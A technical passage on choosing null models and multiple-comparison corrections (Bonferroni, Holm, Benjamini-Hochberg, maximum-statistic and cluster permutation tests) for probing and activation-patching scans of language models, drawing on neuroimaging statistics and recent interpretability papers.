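Shuffled labels carry over from brain imaging with little change. Untrained networks have no real counterpart in brain imaging, since nobody can reset the connections in a living brain and scan it again. They also involve a different kind of null hypothesis, because the labels in a coin-toss experiment might make no difference, but nobody believes that a trained model is a random draw from untrained ones. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses, calls its random-weight models "a matched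 reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with them measures what training adds beyond the architecture, the tokeniser and the fitted predictor.

### BERT against 100 random networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025), Maxime Méloux and three colleagues fed 300 film reviews to a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over the tokens of each review. Without correction for multiple comparisons, several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out reviews better than chance.

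Correcting for the number of tests removes correlations that arose by chance, such as those in the dead salmon's voxels, but it doesn't remove the probe's success on an untrained network, which wasn't just luck. A network with random weights still gives every word its own vector, so the average vector for a review depends on which words the review contains. A probe can learn from these averages that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. The activations do carry information about sentiment, but all of it was already in the text.

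Méloux and colleagues therefore compared trained models with random ones on three tasks. They computed the Monte Carlo p-value with $B = 100$. For each null run, they reinitialised the network's weights and trained a new probe on its activations.

The sentiment test used a linear probe at each layer of BERT, trained on 1,000 sentences from film reviews with tenfold cross-validation (training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation). Probes at every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At the 5% level, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at every layer. The gap between trained and random networks widened in the later layers.

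The probes labelled the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier research had found, and only these layers were significantly better than the random networks. The improvement over the random networks was also much smaller than the improvement over a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

The geography task repeated an experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who had looked for signs that language models contain a map of the world. The probe estimated the locations of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model. With random networks, it still reached an $R^2$ of about 0.38 at the last layer, accounting for about 38% of the variation in location. This is probably because places whose names share a token, such as "San" or "burg", tend to be in the same parts of the world. In the trained model, $R^2$ rose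 slightly with depth, and by the final layers it was about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. The Monte Carlo p-value doesn't show how large this gap is, because with 100 null runs it can't fall below 0.0099.

Testing against random networks instead of guessing changes the results differently for each task. In BERT, sentiment accuracy would have been significant at every layer when tested against guessing, but it is significant at none when tested against random networks. Part-of-speech accuracy remains significant only in a band of middle layers, and geography accuracy remains significant in the top layers. Correcting for the number of layers could not have produced these changes, because the accuracies that lost significance were too far above guessing to be due to chance.

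### Is a random network the right comparison?

Comparing a result with one from an untrained network is worthwhile because BERT's sentiment probes failed even this test. The test can be criticised as too weak, since training changes almost everything about a network, and beating an untrained one is therefore little evidence for a particular mechanism. Méloux and colleagues partly agree, calling the removal of dead-salmon results "a very low bar". A result that passes can then be tested against a stricter null. For example, trained embeddings already place "excellent" near "superb", so reinitialising only the layers above them tests what those layers contribute. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* goes further, basing its main comparison on two sets of trained models, one trained on simple stories and the other on code.

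Random networks can also be strong baselines. For *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers added a vector to a model's activations somewhere in a list and trained probes to find where. When the probes read activations far beyond the list, they did worse on the pretrained model than on random networks. Theoretical chance can be a misleading baseline too. Even with no added vector to find, the probe on the pretrained model was right in 77 of 540 cases, a score that only 1.4% of label shuffles matched. The cause is unknown, so the researchers compared their results with these runs without an added vector as well as with chance.

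The opposite complaint is that a random network is too strict a null for some claims. If a probe reads sentiment with 80% accuracy from both a trained layer and a random one, sentiment is still readable in the trained layer, and the model may well use it. Méloux and colleagues make this point about their own part-of-speech result, noting that the layers that failed the test still contain the information, much of which is already available in the token embeddings.

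The null has to match the claim. Held-out data and shuffled labels are enough to test the claim "A probe can read sentiment at layer 6." The claim "The model has learned to represent sentiment by layer 6" implies that training made a difference, which an equally good score on an untrained network can refute. Papers often report evidence for the first claim but discuss the second. For a deception detector, the first kind of claim may be enough as long as the detector is used on prompts that resemble its training prompts. A detector that relies on telltale words will fail when the wording changes, and an equally good score on an untrained network is an early sign of this problem.

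An untrained network is usually too weak a null for patching scans. It cannot answer the question in the prompt, so patching it hardly changes the probability of the right answer, and nearly any effect in a trained model will look large by comparison. A control patch or a random direction gives a more useful null.

The compute these checks need is not a good reason to skip them, because no null in the table requires training a language model. Shuffling labels reuses stored activations, and a reinitialised network needs one pass over the prompts for each null run.

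### Separating the model from the prompt

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) used two nulls on the same probe, so the two can be compared directly. Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests for something mildly at odds with common values, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a clarifying question in 42 cases and responded in some other way in 58. Jalal-Kamali trained probes to predict which it would do from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

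Each activation has 8,192 numbers, so a probe with 100 examples can fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is a signal. Jalal-Kamali scored the probes only on held-out prompts, and built the null by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, 200 times per layer. Accuracy, weighted so that chance is 0.5, was 0.63 at layer 0 and levelled off at 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. From layer 16 on, accuracy was higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffles, which gives a p-value of about 0.005.

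The study ran 20 tests, one on every fourth layer of the 80-layer model. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0025, but 200 shuffles cannot produce a p-value that small, so no layer could have passed, however strong its signal. This barely weakens the finding, because 16 layers in a row beat every shuffle, which is unlikely to happen by luck. But 200 shuffles would be too few for a scan in which only one layer stood out.

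As a second null, Jalal-Kamali gave the same prompts to a different model, Llama-3.2-1B, which had not written any of the responses, and trained the same kind of probe on its activations. This probe reached 0.72. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and a small model can detect that too. So about 0.22 of the 70B model's advantage over guessing, which is at most 0.37, was available from the prompt alone. Label shuffles could not have revealed this, because they also break the connection between the labels and the ambiguity of the prompts.

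Only the remaining gap of about 14 points could reflect the larger model's own decision, and that gap is less certain than the whole result looks when compared with the shuffles. With 100 prompts, the two accuracies have standard errors of roughly 0.03 and 0.05 from sampling alone, so the gap is about two and a half times its standard error. Jalal-Kamali also notes that the larger model may just process the same prompt in more detail. A small model is a convenient null for deception scans because honest and dishonest prompts nearly always differ in wording.

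Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained probes to predict these labels. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model.

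The control task also changed which of ELMo's layers looked best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which makes memorising easier there. Ranking layers by raw accuracy can therefore select the layer that best preserves word identity.

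*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels. The labels depend on the identity of the word, which the activations do encode, so success on the control task does not come from the probe alone. The paper poses the probing task to the model as a prompt instead of training a separate classifier. This approach scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, although another test had suggested that it was less prone to learning the task by itself. Low selectivity is therefore weak evidence against a probe. The comparison between ELMo's layers is less affected by this objection, because it uses the same kind of probe on both.

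### Random directions

Another common experiment removes from the activations the direction that a probe found, and measures the damage to the model's performance. If $h$ is the activation and $\hat{w}$ the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the model continues with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Removing any direction might do some harm, so the natural null is to remove a random direction at the same layer. Jalal-Kamali used one random direction for each half of the data. Removing the probed direction at every layer cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction left 19 and 23. Removing the random direction did change the wording of most responses, so it affected the model. With only one random direction ($B = 1$), the Monte Carlo p-value cannot fall below 0.5, so this comparison is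 only an illustration. The study's statistical evidence comes from comparing responses to the same prompts with and without the probed direction.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, compared each probe direction with 500 random ones, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002. The models were small networks that track a running state, such as the number of open brackets in a string. Jiang applied Holm's procedure to the eight main tests, and all the corrected p-values were 0.02 or less, close to the minimum possible value of 8/501, or about 0.016.

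Even 500 random directions can be too weak a null. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others, so removing a random direction usually changes them very little. In most of Jiang's models, the probe direction carried tens of times as much variation as a random one. As a stricter null, Jiang drew 10,000 candidates and kept the 200 whose variation was closest to that of the probe direction. Removing the probe direction still reduced accuracy more than removing any of the 200. In a transformer that tracks brackets, removing the probe direction lowered accuracy by 64%, while removing a matched direction lowered it by an average of 0.0001%.

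This rules out the explanation that removing any direction with that much variation would be harmful, but it does not show that the model needs the information the probe was reading. After removing the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations, and it was as accurate as the first (1.000 for both in one case), because the activations also stored the same information along other directions.

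To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang deleted one probe direction after another, retraining the probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or the number of deletions reached a set limit. The null for this procedure should use the same number of random directions, because large deletions do damage by themselves. In the bracket-tracking transformer, whose activations have 128 dimensions, deleting 32 probe directions removed 83% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for 32 random directions. With 100 directions the figures were 93% and 59%, so random deletion reproduced more than half of the apparent effect of losing the information.

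## Correcting cell by cell: Bonferroni, false discovery rate and the maximum statistic

After choosing a null, the researcher needs a threshold for the whole map. In the 640-cell scan, with 200 prompt pairs and two-sided tests, the common procedures give thresholds from |z| = 2.9 to |z| = 3.95, where z is the effect at a cell divided by its standard error. The procedures differ in which error rate they control and whether they use the correlation between cells.

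### Bonferroni and Holm

For 640 cells, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/640 = 0.000078, or |z| = 3.95. The proof that it controls the family-wise error rate is one line. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so if $m_0$ of the cells have no effect,

$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) \le m_0 \times \frac{0.05}{640} \le 0.05$$

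This holds however the cells are correlated, though correlation makes the method stricter than necessary. If the 640 cells form 40 blocks of 16 identical cells, for example, the family-wise error rate is at most 40 × 0.000078, or 0.3%. Some brain imaging papers, including *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (Winkler, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), incorrectly state that the method assumes independent tests.

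Holm's step-down version sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/640, the next with 0.05/639, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. The chance of any false positive is still at most 5%. Suppose $m_0$ of the 640 cells have no effect. Only cells with real effects can pass before the first of these does, and there are at most $640 - m_0$ of them, so the first false positive must have a p-value of at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ cells has a p-value that low is at most 5%.

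Holm's procedure finds everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's. But the gain is tiny in a large scan. After 40 cells have passed, the limit is 0.05/600, which lowers the required |z| from 3.95 to 3.93. The gain is larger in small families. When six of Singh and colleagues' 16 scores had passed, the limit for the seventh was 0.05/10 instead of 0.05/16.

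### Ranking the p-values

Corrections of this kind tend to miss too many real effects in brain images, which is why Genovese, Lazar and Nichols, in *Thresholding of statistical maps in functional neuroimaging using the false discovery rate*, brought a more lenient approach into the field. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

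$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

Every p-value up to that rank passes. Winkler, Taylor and colleagues work through an example with 17 p-values and $q = 0.20$. These are the eight smallest:

| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank × 0.20/17) | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.012 | yes |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.024 | yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.035 | yes |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.047 | yes |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.059 | yes |
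| 6 | 0.066 | 0.071 | yes |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.082 | no |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.094 | no |

None of the other nine meets its limit either, so six tests pass. Holm's procedure at the same 20% would pass two. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit and passes every test up to that rank, so a test can pass even if its p-value exceeds its own limit. If the fifth p-value were 0.060, it would exceed its limit of 0.059, but the test would still pass because the sixth p-value is within its limit.

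In the 640-cell scan, the threshold depends on how many cells have real effects. Suppose again that 40 do, and that these effects are strong enough to pass at any of these thresholds. At $q = 0.05$ the procedure then reports about 42 cells, two of them false, and the p-value limit is about 0.0033 (|z| = 2.94). Without correction, the map had about 70 significant cells, 30 of them false. If only one cell has a very small p-value, the limit for that cell is 0.05/640, the same as Bonferroni's.

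Strong effects loosen the limit for weak ones, so the results depend on which cells the researcher includes. Many patching scans contain cells that are bound to show a large effect, such as the changed token in the earliest layers and the last token in the latest ones. If 200 such cells join the 40 interesting ones, the limit rises to about 0.019, and about eight false cells pass among the remaining 400. The false discovery rate is still below 5%, but only because the obvious cells count as discoveries. For this reason, *Mass univariate analysis of event-related brain potentials/fields I* (Groppe, Urbach and Kutas, 2011), a guide to testing electrical brain recordings, recommends leaving expected effects out of the search.

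### What correlation does to the false discovery rate

In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate for independent tests and under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, this dependence means that a high value at a cell with no effect never makes high values elsewhere less likely. One-sided tests on normally distributed statistics meet this condition if no cell without an effect is negatively correlated with any other cell, as *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) explains. Most probe scans probably come close to meeting it, because they are one-sided (only accuracy above chance counts as a finding) and their cells share the same prompts.

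Patching scans are usually two-sided, because a patch can push the output either way. Statisticians had long conjectured that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also controls the false discovery rate for two-sided tests with any pattern of correlation. Ghosh and Sarkar (2025) still described the question as open in *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing*. In July 2026, *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* and *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* disproved the conjecture.

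This removes a guarantee, but the false discovery rate can still stay below its nominal level. Winkler, Taylor and colleagues simulated 2,000 two-sided tests with a correlation of 0.25 between them. At a nominal 5%, the actual false discovery rate was between 2.6% and 4.5%, depending on how many real effects they added.

Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that is valid under any dependence. It divides every limit by

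$$c(m) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$$

which is about 7.04 for 640 tests. This is a heavy penalty. The limit for the top-ranked cell becomes 0.000011, seven times stricter than Bonferroni's, and only from the eighth rank on is the limit more lenient than 0.05/640. A researcher who expects a handful of cells would do better with Holm's procedure, which is also valid under any dependence and controls a stricter error rate.

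The false discovery rate is an average over many scans, and when cells are correlated, the proportion of false discoveries in a single scan can be far from that average. Groppe and colleagues cite a simulation at a nominal rate of 10% in which, under some settings, one analysis in ten had at least 29% false positives among its significant results.

The false discovery rate also applies to the whole list of findings, not to parts of it. In another simulation by Winkler, Taylor and colleagues, a quarter of 2,000 independent tests had negative effects and none had positive ones. The overall false discovery rate was 3.9%, yet 99.9% of the runs reported at least one positive effect, all of them false. In a patching scan, a researcher could easily misread such cells as a few places where the model suppresses the answer. Running the procedure separately on the positive and negative results lowered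 the error rate on the positive side, which had no real effects, to 5.2%. But when there are no effects at all, splitting the results this way doubles the chance of at least one false finding to about 10%.

### One threshold from the largest value

The maximum-statistic permutation test controls the family-wise error rate, as Bonferroni's method does, but takes the correlation between cells into account. Statisticians also call it maxT or the Westfall-Young procedure. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) traces its use in that field to a 1996 paper by Holmes and colleagues. For the 640-cell scan it works like this:

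1. Compute a statistic at every cell with the real labels, such as |t| for the difference between "lie" and "truth" prompts, and record the largest of the 640 values.
2. Toss a coin for each of the 200 pairs and swap the pair's labels if it lands heads. Use the same swaps at every cell.
3. Recompute all 640 statistics and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled maxima, then add the real maximum to make 1,000.
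5. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima. The exact rule, which *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling* gives, makes it the 51st largest of the 1,000, so that 50 lie above it.
6. Report every cell whose real statistic exceeds the threshold.

A cell's corrected p-value is the share of the 1,000 maxima that are at least as large as its own statistic.

Groppe and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three people and two electrodes, whose real t-values are 4.63 and 3.74. With three people there are eight patterns of sign flips, and the largest |t| across the two electrodes is 4.63, 1.18, 0.32 or 0.28, each in two of the patterns. Two of the eight maxima are at least as large as 3.74, so both electrodes have a two-sided corrected p-value of 2/8 = 0.25. This is the smallest p-value possible with three people, so no electrode could pass the usual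 0.05 threshold.

Ten templates are enough in principle for the maximum statistic, although they were too few for Bonferroni's method with permutation p-values. Their 1,024 sign patterns give 1,024 maxima, and a cell passes if its statistic exceeds the 52nd largest. The t threshold will still be high with so few templates. In Groppe and colleagues' main example, with eight people and 5,226 tests, it was |t| = 8.73.

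### Why the maximum controls the error rate

A scan contains a false positive if and only if the largest statistic among the cells without an effect exceeds the threshold. If no cell has an effect, the real maximum is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, as with the Monte Carlo p-value, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top 50.

Now suppose that some cells do have an effect, and let $N$ be the set of cells that do not. Let $q$ be the threshold from all 640 cells and $q_N$ the one that the cells in $N$ would have given on their own. In every shuffle, the largest of all 640 values is at least as large as the largest in $N$, so $q \ge q_N$. With $T_c$ for the real statistic at cell $c$,

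$$P\left(\max_{c \in N} T_c > q\right) \le P\left(\max_{c \in N} T_c > q_N\right) \le 0.05$$

The guarantee therefore also covers the empty cells of a map that contains real effects elsewhere, a property called strong control. The last step assumes that the cells in $N$ jointly behave the same way under the real labels as under shuffled ones. In a simple two-group comparison, this holds if those cells have the same joint distribution in both groups, according to Hemerik (2025) in *Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control*. The assumption could fail if lies and truths have the same average in a cell but very different spreads. Hemerik cites simulations in which permutation methods tolerated a difference in correlation between the groups well, while large differences in spread were potentially more harmful.

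Correlation lowers the threshold because step 2 applies the same swaps to every cell, so cells that rise and fall together in the real data also do so in the shuffled data. The largest of 640 similar values tends to be smaller than the largest of 640 unrelated ones. If the 640 cells behave like 100 independent ones, the threshold is about |z| = 3.48 (p = 0.05/100 = 0.0005). It would be about 3.23 for 40 blocks of identical cells, and 1.96, the usual threshold for a single test, if all 640 cells were identical. The method doesn't require estimating the correlation or the number of effectively independent cells, because the shuffled maxima already reflect them.

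Lowering the threshold from 3.95 to 3.48 is useful because an effect that would average z = 3.7 over repeated scans then passes 59% of the time instead of 40%.

The following table compares the procedures on the 640-cell scan with 40 strong effects, assuming that the cells behave like 100 independent ones.

| Procedure, at 5% | Highest p-value that passes | z-score needed | False cells expected among the other 600 |
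|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 1.96 | 30 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.0033 | 2.94 | 2 |
| Maximum statistic | 0.0005 | 3.48 | 0.3 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 0.00045 | 3.51 | 0.3 |
| Holm | 0.000083 | 3.93 | 0.05 |
| Bonferroni | 0.000078 | 3.95 | 0.05 |

When none of the 640 cells has an effect, a procedure that limits the chance of any false positive to 5% can still produce 0.32 false cells per scan on average, because correlated false cells come in groups. If 95% of scans have no false cells, the other 5% must average about six each. So even after this correction, a patch of six neighbouring cells may be no more evidence than a single cell.

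The permutation threshold can be higher than Bonferroni's. Eklund, Andersson and Knutsson (2011), in *Fast Random Permutation Tests Enable Objective Evaluation of Methods*, found this in brain scans of one person when they took the Bonferroni threshold from the textbook t-distribution. The textbook formula assumes normally distributed data, and the far tail, which determines the Bonferroni threshold, is sensitive to departures from normality. A few extreme prompts could cause the same problem in a model scan. If the maximum statistic gives a threshold well above |z| = 3.95 for 200 pairs, the formula's p-values are probably too small.

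### Putting the cells on one scale

A single threshold for the whole map makes sense only if a given value is equally unlikely to arise by chance at every cell, which is rarely true of raw effects. Suppose that a patching scan measures changes in log-probability, and that the standard error is 0.5 in the four noisiest layers and 0.05 in the other 28. Nearly every maximum will come from the 80 noisy cells. If those cells are independent, the threshold will be about 1.7. That is 3.4 standard errors in a noisy layer but 34 in a quiet one, so even a very clear effect in a quiet layer would miss the threshold.

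The family-wise error rate is still correct in this example, so a check for false positives would not reveal the problem. The scan cannot detect anything in 28 of its 32 layers, and the map would make the effect appear to be in the noisy ones.

The usual solution is to divide each effect by its standard error, which gives a t-value. In their 2014 paper on permutation methods, Winkler and colleagues advise against raw regression coefficients and recommend statistics like the t-value, whose distribution when there is no effect does not depend on unknown features of the data such as its noise level.

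Probe accuracies and AUCs don't come with a reliable standard error, because cross-validation reuses the same prompts. Here the researcher can take each cell's mean and standard deviation over the shuffles and convert every score, real or shuffled, to

$$z_c = \frac{T_c - \text{mean}_c}{\text{sd}_c}$$

before looking for the maximum. Higger (2026), in *GLOW*, does something similar for brain regions of different sizes, whose raw statistics are not comparable. Higger points out that imperfect scaling cannot raise the error rate when there are no effects, as long as the real and the shuffled data go through the same steps. It only affects which regions have a fair chance of passing. For the same reason, the mean and standard deviation should include the real score along with the shuffled ones.

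Another way to equalise the cells is to convert every score to a p-value and record the smallest p-value in each shuffle. Winkler and colleagues warn that this can lose a lot of power, because permutation p-values can only take certain values. With 999 shuffles, the smallest is 0.001. If the 640 cells are independent, about 47% of the shuffles will contain that value in at least one cell by chance. The lowest corrected p-value any cell could get is then about 0.47, so no cell can reach significance.

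### What the shuffles cost

Bonferroni's method needs no shuffles when a formula supplies the p-values. When the p-values come from B shuffles, the smallest possible one is $1/(B+1)$, so getting down to the threshold of 0.05/640 takes at least 12,799 shuffles. The maximum statistic works with 999, because it needs the 95th percentile of one distribution instead of the extreme tails of 640. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's requirement falls between these two. With 999 shuffles, no cell can pass it unless at least 13 do, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.001 and the procedure's limit only reaches that at the thirteenth rank.

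Using more than 999 shuffles helps if they take little compute. Eklund and colleagues repeated a whole permutation test 1,000 times on the same brain scan. With 1,000 shuffles per test, thresholds within one standard deviation of the average corresponded to error rates between 4.4% and 5.9%. With 10,000 shuffles, the range was 4.8% to 5.2%. A cell close to the threshold may therefore pass in one run and fail in the next, so the researcher should fix the random seed in advance or use more shuffles.

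The computation needed for each shuffle depends on the type of scan. For probes, the researcher can reuse the stored activations but has to retrain the probe at every cell on the shuffled labels and repeat any choice of penalty. Eklund and colleagues make the same point about classifiers trained on brain images. For 640 cells, 999 shuffles require training about 639,000 probes, or 6.4 million with tenfold cross-validation. With 12,799 shuffles, those totals rise to about 8.2 million and 82 million.

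A linear probe trained by least squares with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ allows a shortcut. With labels coded as −1 and 1, its predictions for the held-out prompts are

$$\hat{y}_{\text{test}} = X_{\text{test}}\left(X_{\text{train}}^\top X_{\text{train}} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} X_{\text{train}}^\top\, y_{\text{train}}$$

where each row of $X$ is the activation for one prompt. Everything to the left of $y_{\text{train}}$ depends only on the activations, so the researcher can compute it once per cell and fold, and each shuffle then costs one multiplication. Logistic regression has no such formula and needs a new fit each time.

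Patching is expensive at the start and cheap afterwards. Patching 640 cells for 200 pairs takes 128,000 runs of the model, or twice that with a control patch for each. Storing the activations of the unpatched run helps, because nothing below the patched layer changes and each run can start from there, saving about half the computation on average. The result is a table with one effect $d$ for every pair and cell. To shuffle, the researcher flips the signs of whole rows, without running the model again. The squares of the effects stay the same, so in

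$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{(\overline{d^2} - \bar{d}^2)/(n-1)}}$$

only the average $\bar{d}$ needs recomputing, where $n$ is the number of pairs.

This saving disappears if the null consists of random directions or reinitialised networks. Each draw then changes what happens inside the model, so it requires repeating all the patched runs, and 999 draws would take 128 million runs. Testing a few cells chosen in advance is more realistic in that case.

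### False discovery rate correction across the layers of four models

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, combined the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a check across models. They studied how much each word in a ten-word window contributes, through each layer, to predicting the next word in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They slid the window along eight texts one word at a time, so the same words appeared at every position.

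They asked whether position matters differently for content words, such as nouns and verbs, than for function words, such as "the" and "of". For each layer, they compared the two kinds of word by the share of importance that fell on the first two positions and the share that fell on the last two. To test the differences, they shuffled the word-type labels 1,000 times per layer, recomputed the shares each time, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across layers. They reported a difference at a given depth only if it passed at 5% and had the same direction in all four models.

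Function words depended more on being near the end of the window in most of the models' layers, and content words gained more from being near the beginning.

The 1,000 shuffles were enough. Three of the models have 32 layers, so the limit for a single layer is 0.05/32 = 0.0016, and 1,000 shuffles can produce p-values as low as about 0.001. The agreement rule is much stricter than the correction across layers. If there were no difference and the models' results were independent, the chance that all four would pass an uncorrected 5% test in the same direction at a given depth would be less than one in a million. The rule also prevents most errors about the direction of an effect in two-sided tests. However, it reduces sensitivity, since an effect that each model detects 80% of the time would appear in all four only 41% of the time.

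But the models' results were not independent, because all four read the same eight texts. The shuffles also treated individual words as interchangeable, although neighbouring words share their context and some words, such as "the", recur often. This probably makes the p-values too small, and neither the correction across layers nor the agreement between models fixes this. When Rahimi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a 50-word window on two stories and three of the models, they found significant differences only in the early layers. The difference between word types is therefore better supported for early layers than for all layers.

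### Which procedure to use

If a claim depends on one or a few cells, the maximum statistic is usually the best choice. The researcher can name those cells with a 5% risk of any error, and the method loses less power than Holm's procedure when cells are correlated. Groppe and colleagues recommend it for large samples, strong effects, and effects that occupy only a small part of the search. Holm's procedure is better for a short list of tests with p-values from a formula, or when the data can't be shuffled because only the p-values are available.

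The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits a first search whose results will go into further experiments, where a few false leads do little harm. It is a poor basis for claims about a particular cell. A finding that makes up a small share of the list could be entirely false, even when the false discovery rate for the whole list is within the chosen limit.

One compromise is to allow a fixed number of false positives. To allow one false positive, the researcher records the second-largest statistic in each shuffle instead of the largest. In Groppe and colleagues' data, this lowered the threshold from |t| = 8.73 to 7.98, whereas the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure lowered it to 3.00.

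Hemerik's method limits the proportion of false positives in a single scan, instead of the average over many scans. It uses the same table of shuffled statistics as the maximum statistic. A researcher might require 95% confidence that at most 10% of the reported cells are false positives. With that limit, if the method reports fewer than ten cells, the result is identical to that of the maximum statistic. When it reports more, it usually finds many more cells than the maximum statistic does. This makes it an attractive default for a scan that may find either three cells or a hundred, and it requires no additional runs of the model.

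## Pooling neighbouring cells into clusters

Procedures that judge each cell separately can miss an effect that is weak but widespread. Suppose that 12 neighbouring cells in the 640-cell scan all have z-scores of about 2.5. None reaches the maximum-statistic threshold of about 3.48. But if the cells were independent, 12 such values would almost never occur side by side by chance. If the cells were copies of one another, the patch would be no more surprising than a single cell at 2.5, and a scan of this size usually contains some of those by chance. Real cells are partly correlated, so a cluster test shuffles the labels to estimate how large a patch their correlations tend to produce when there is no effect.

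### The cluster permutation test

The usual version comes from *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data* (Maris and Oostenveld, 2007). EEG and MEG record the brain's electrical and magnetic activity at many sensors and moments, which gives a grid of tests much like a grid of layers and tokens. A real brain response usually spans several neighbouring sensors and lasts many milliseconds. Because a permutation test is valid for any statistic, Maris and Oostenveld could choose one that is large when neighbouring cells respond together. The test is still a standard tool for MEG data, according to *A unified framework for spatially resolved cortical activation analysis* (Knieper, Müller-Voggel and colleagues, 2026).

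FieldTrip's *Cluster-based permutation tests on event-related fields*, a tutorial for a widely used software toolbox, gives the steps. In a model scan they become:

1. Compute a statistic at every cell, such as a t-value.
2. Keep the cells above a cut-off, the cluster-forming threshold, for example t > 2.
3. Join kept cells that are neighbours into clusters. In a two-sided test, positive and negative cells form separate clusters.
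4. Add up the t-values in each cluster. The sum is the cluster's mass.
5. Shuffle the labels in the same way for every cell, repeat steps 1 to 4, and record only the largest mass on the map.
6. After 999 shuffles, add the largest real mass to the list. A cluster's corrected p-value is the share of these 1,000 values that are at least as large as its own mass.

Step 5 has to treat each independent unit as a whole. *Structure leads and dominates comprehension in naturalistic reading* (2025), an EEG study, flips the sign of a person's entire time course at once and repeats this 5,000 times. When the template is the unit in a patching scan, the researcher flips the sign of a template's entire map.

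The test keeps the chance of a false positive at 5% for the same reason the maximum statistic does. But its guarantee is narrower, because a significant cluster is evidence that there is an effect somewhere, not that any particular cell in the cluster has one. The shuffles are essential, since cluster tests that use a formula instead have had inflated error rates in brain imaging.

### One map, two thresholds, two answers

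The table gives z-scores from an invented probe scan with six layers and six tokens. Only high scores count as findings, so the test is one-sided. Cells are neighbours if they share an edge.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Layer 5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Layer 4 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
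| Layer 3 | −0.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Layer 2 | −0.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Layer 1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

With a cluster-forming threshold of 2, there are two clusters. The left cluster has five cells at token 2 and two at token 3, with a mass of 11.5 + 4.3 = 15.8. The right one has two cells at token 5, with a mass of 3.4 + 2.6 = 6.0. If only 5% of the shuffled maps contain a cluster with a mass above 13, the left cluster is significant and the right one is not.

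With a threshold of 3, the broad patch disappears and only the cell with 3.4 remains. A cell without an effect has a 0.135% chance of exceeding 3, so at most 36 × 0.135% = 4.9% of shuffled maps contain any cluster. The single cell is therefore significant.

Both tests are valid, but a low threshold is better for detecting broad, weak effects and a high one is better for detecting narrow, strong ones. If the threshold is so high that clusters rarely have more than one cell, the test is almost the same as a test based on the maximum statistic.

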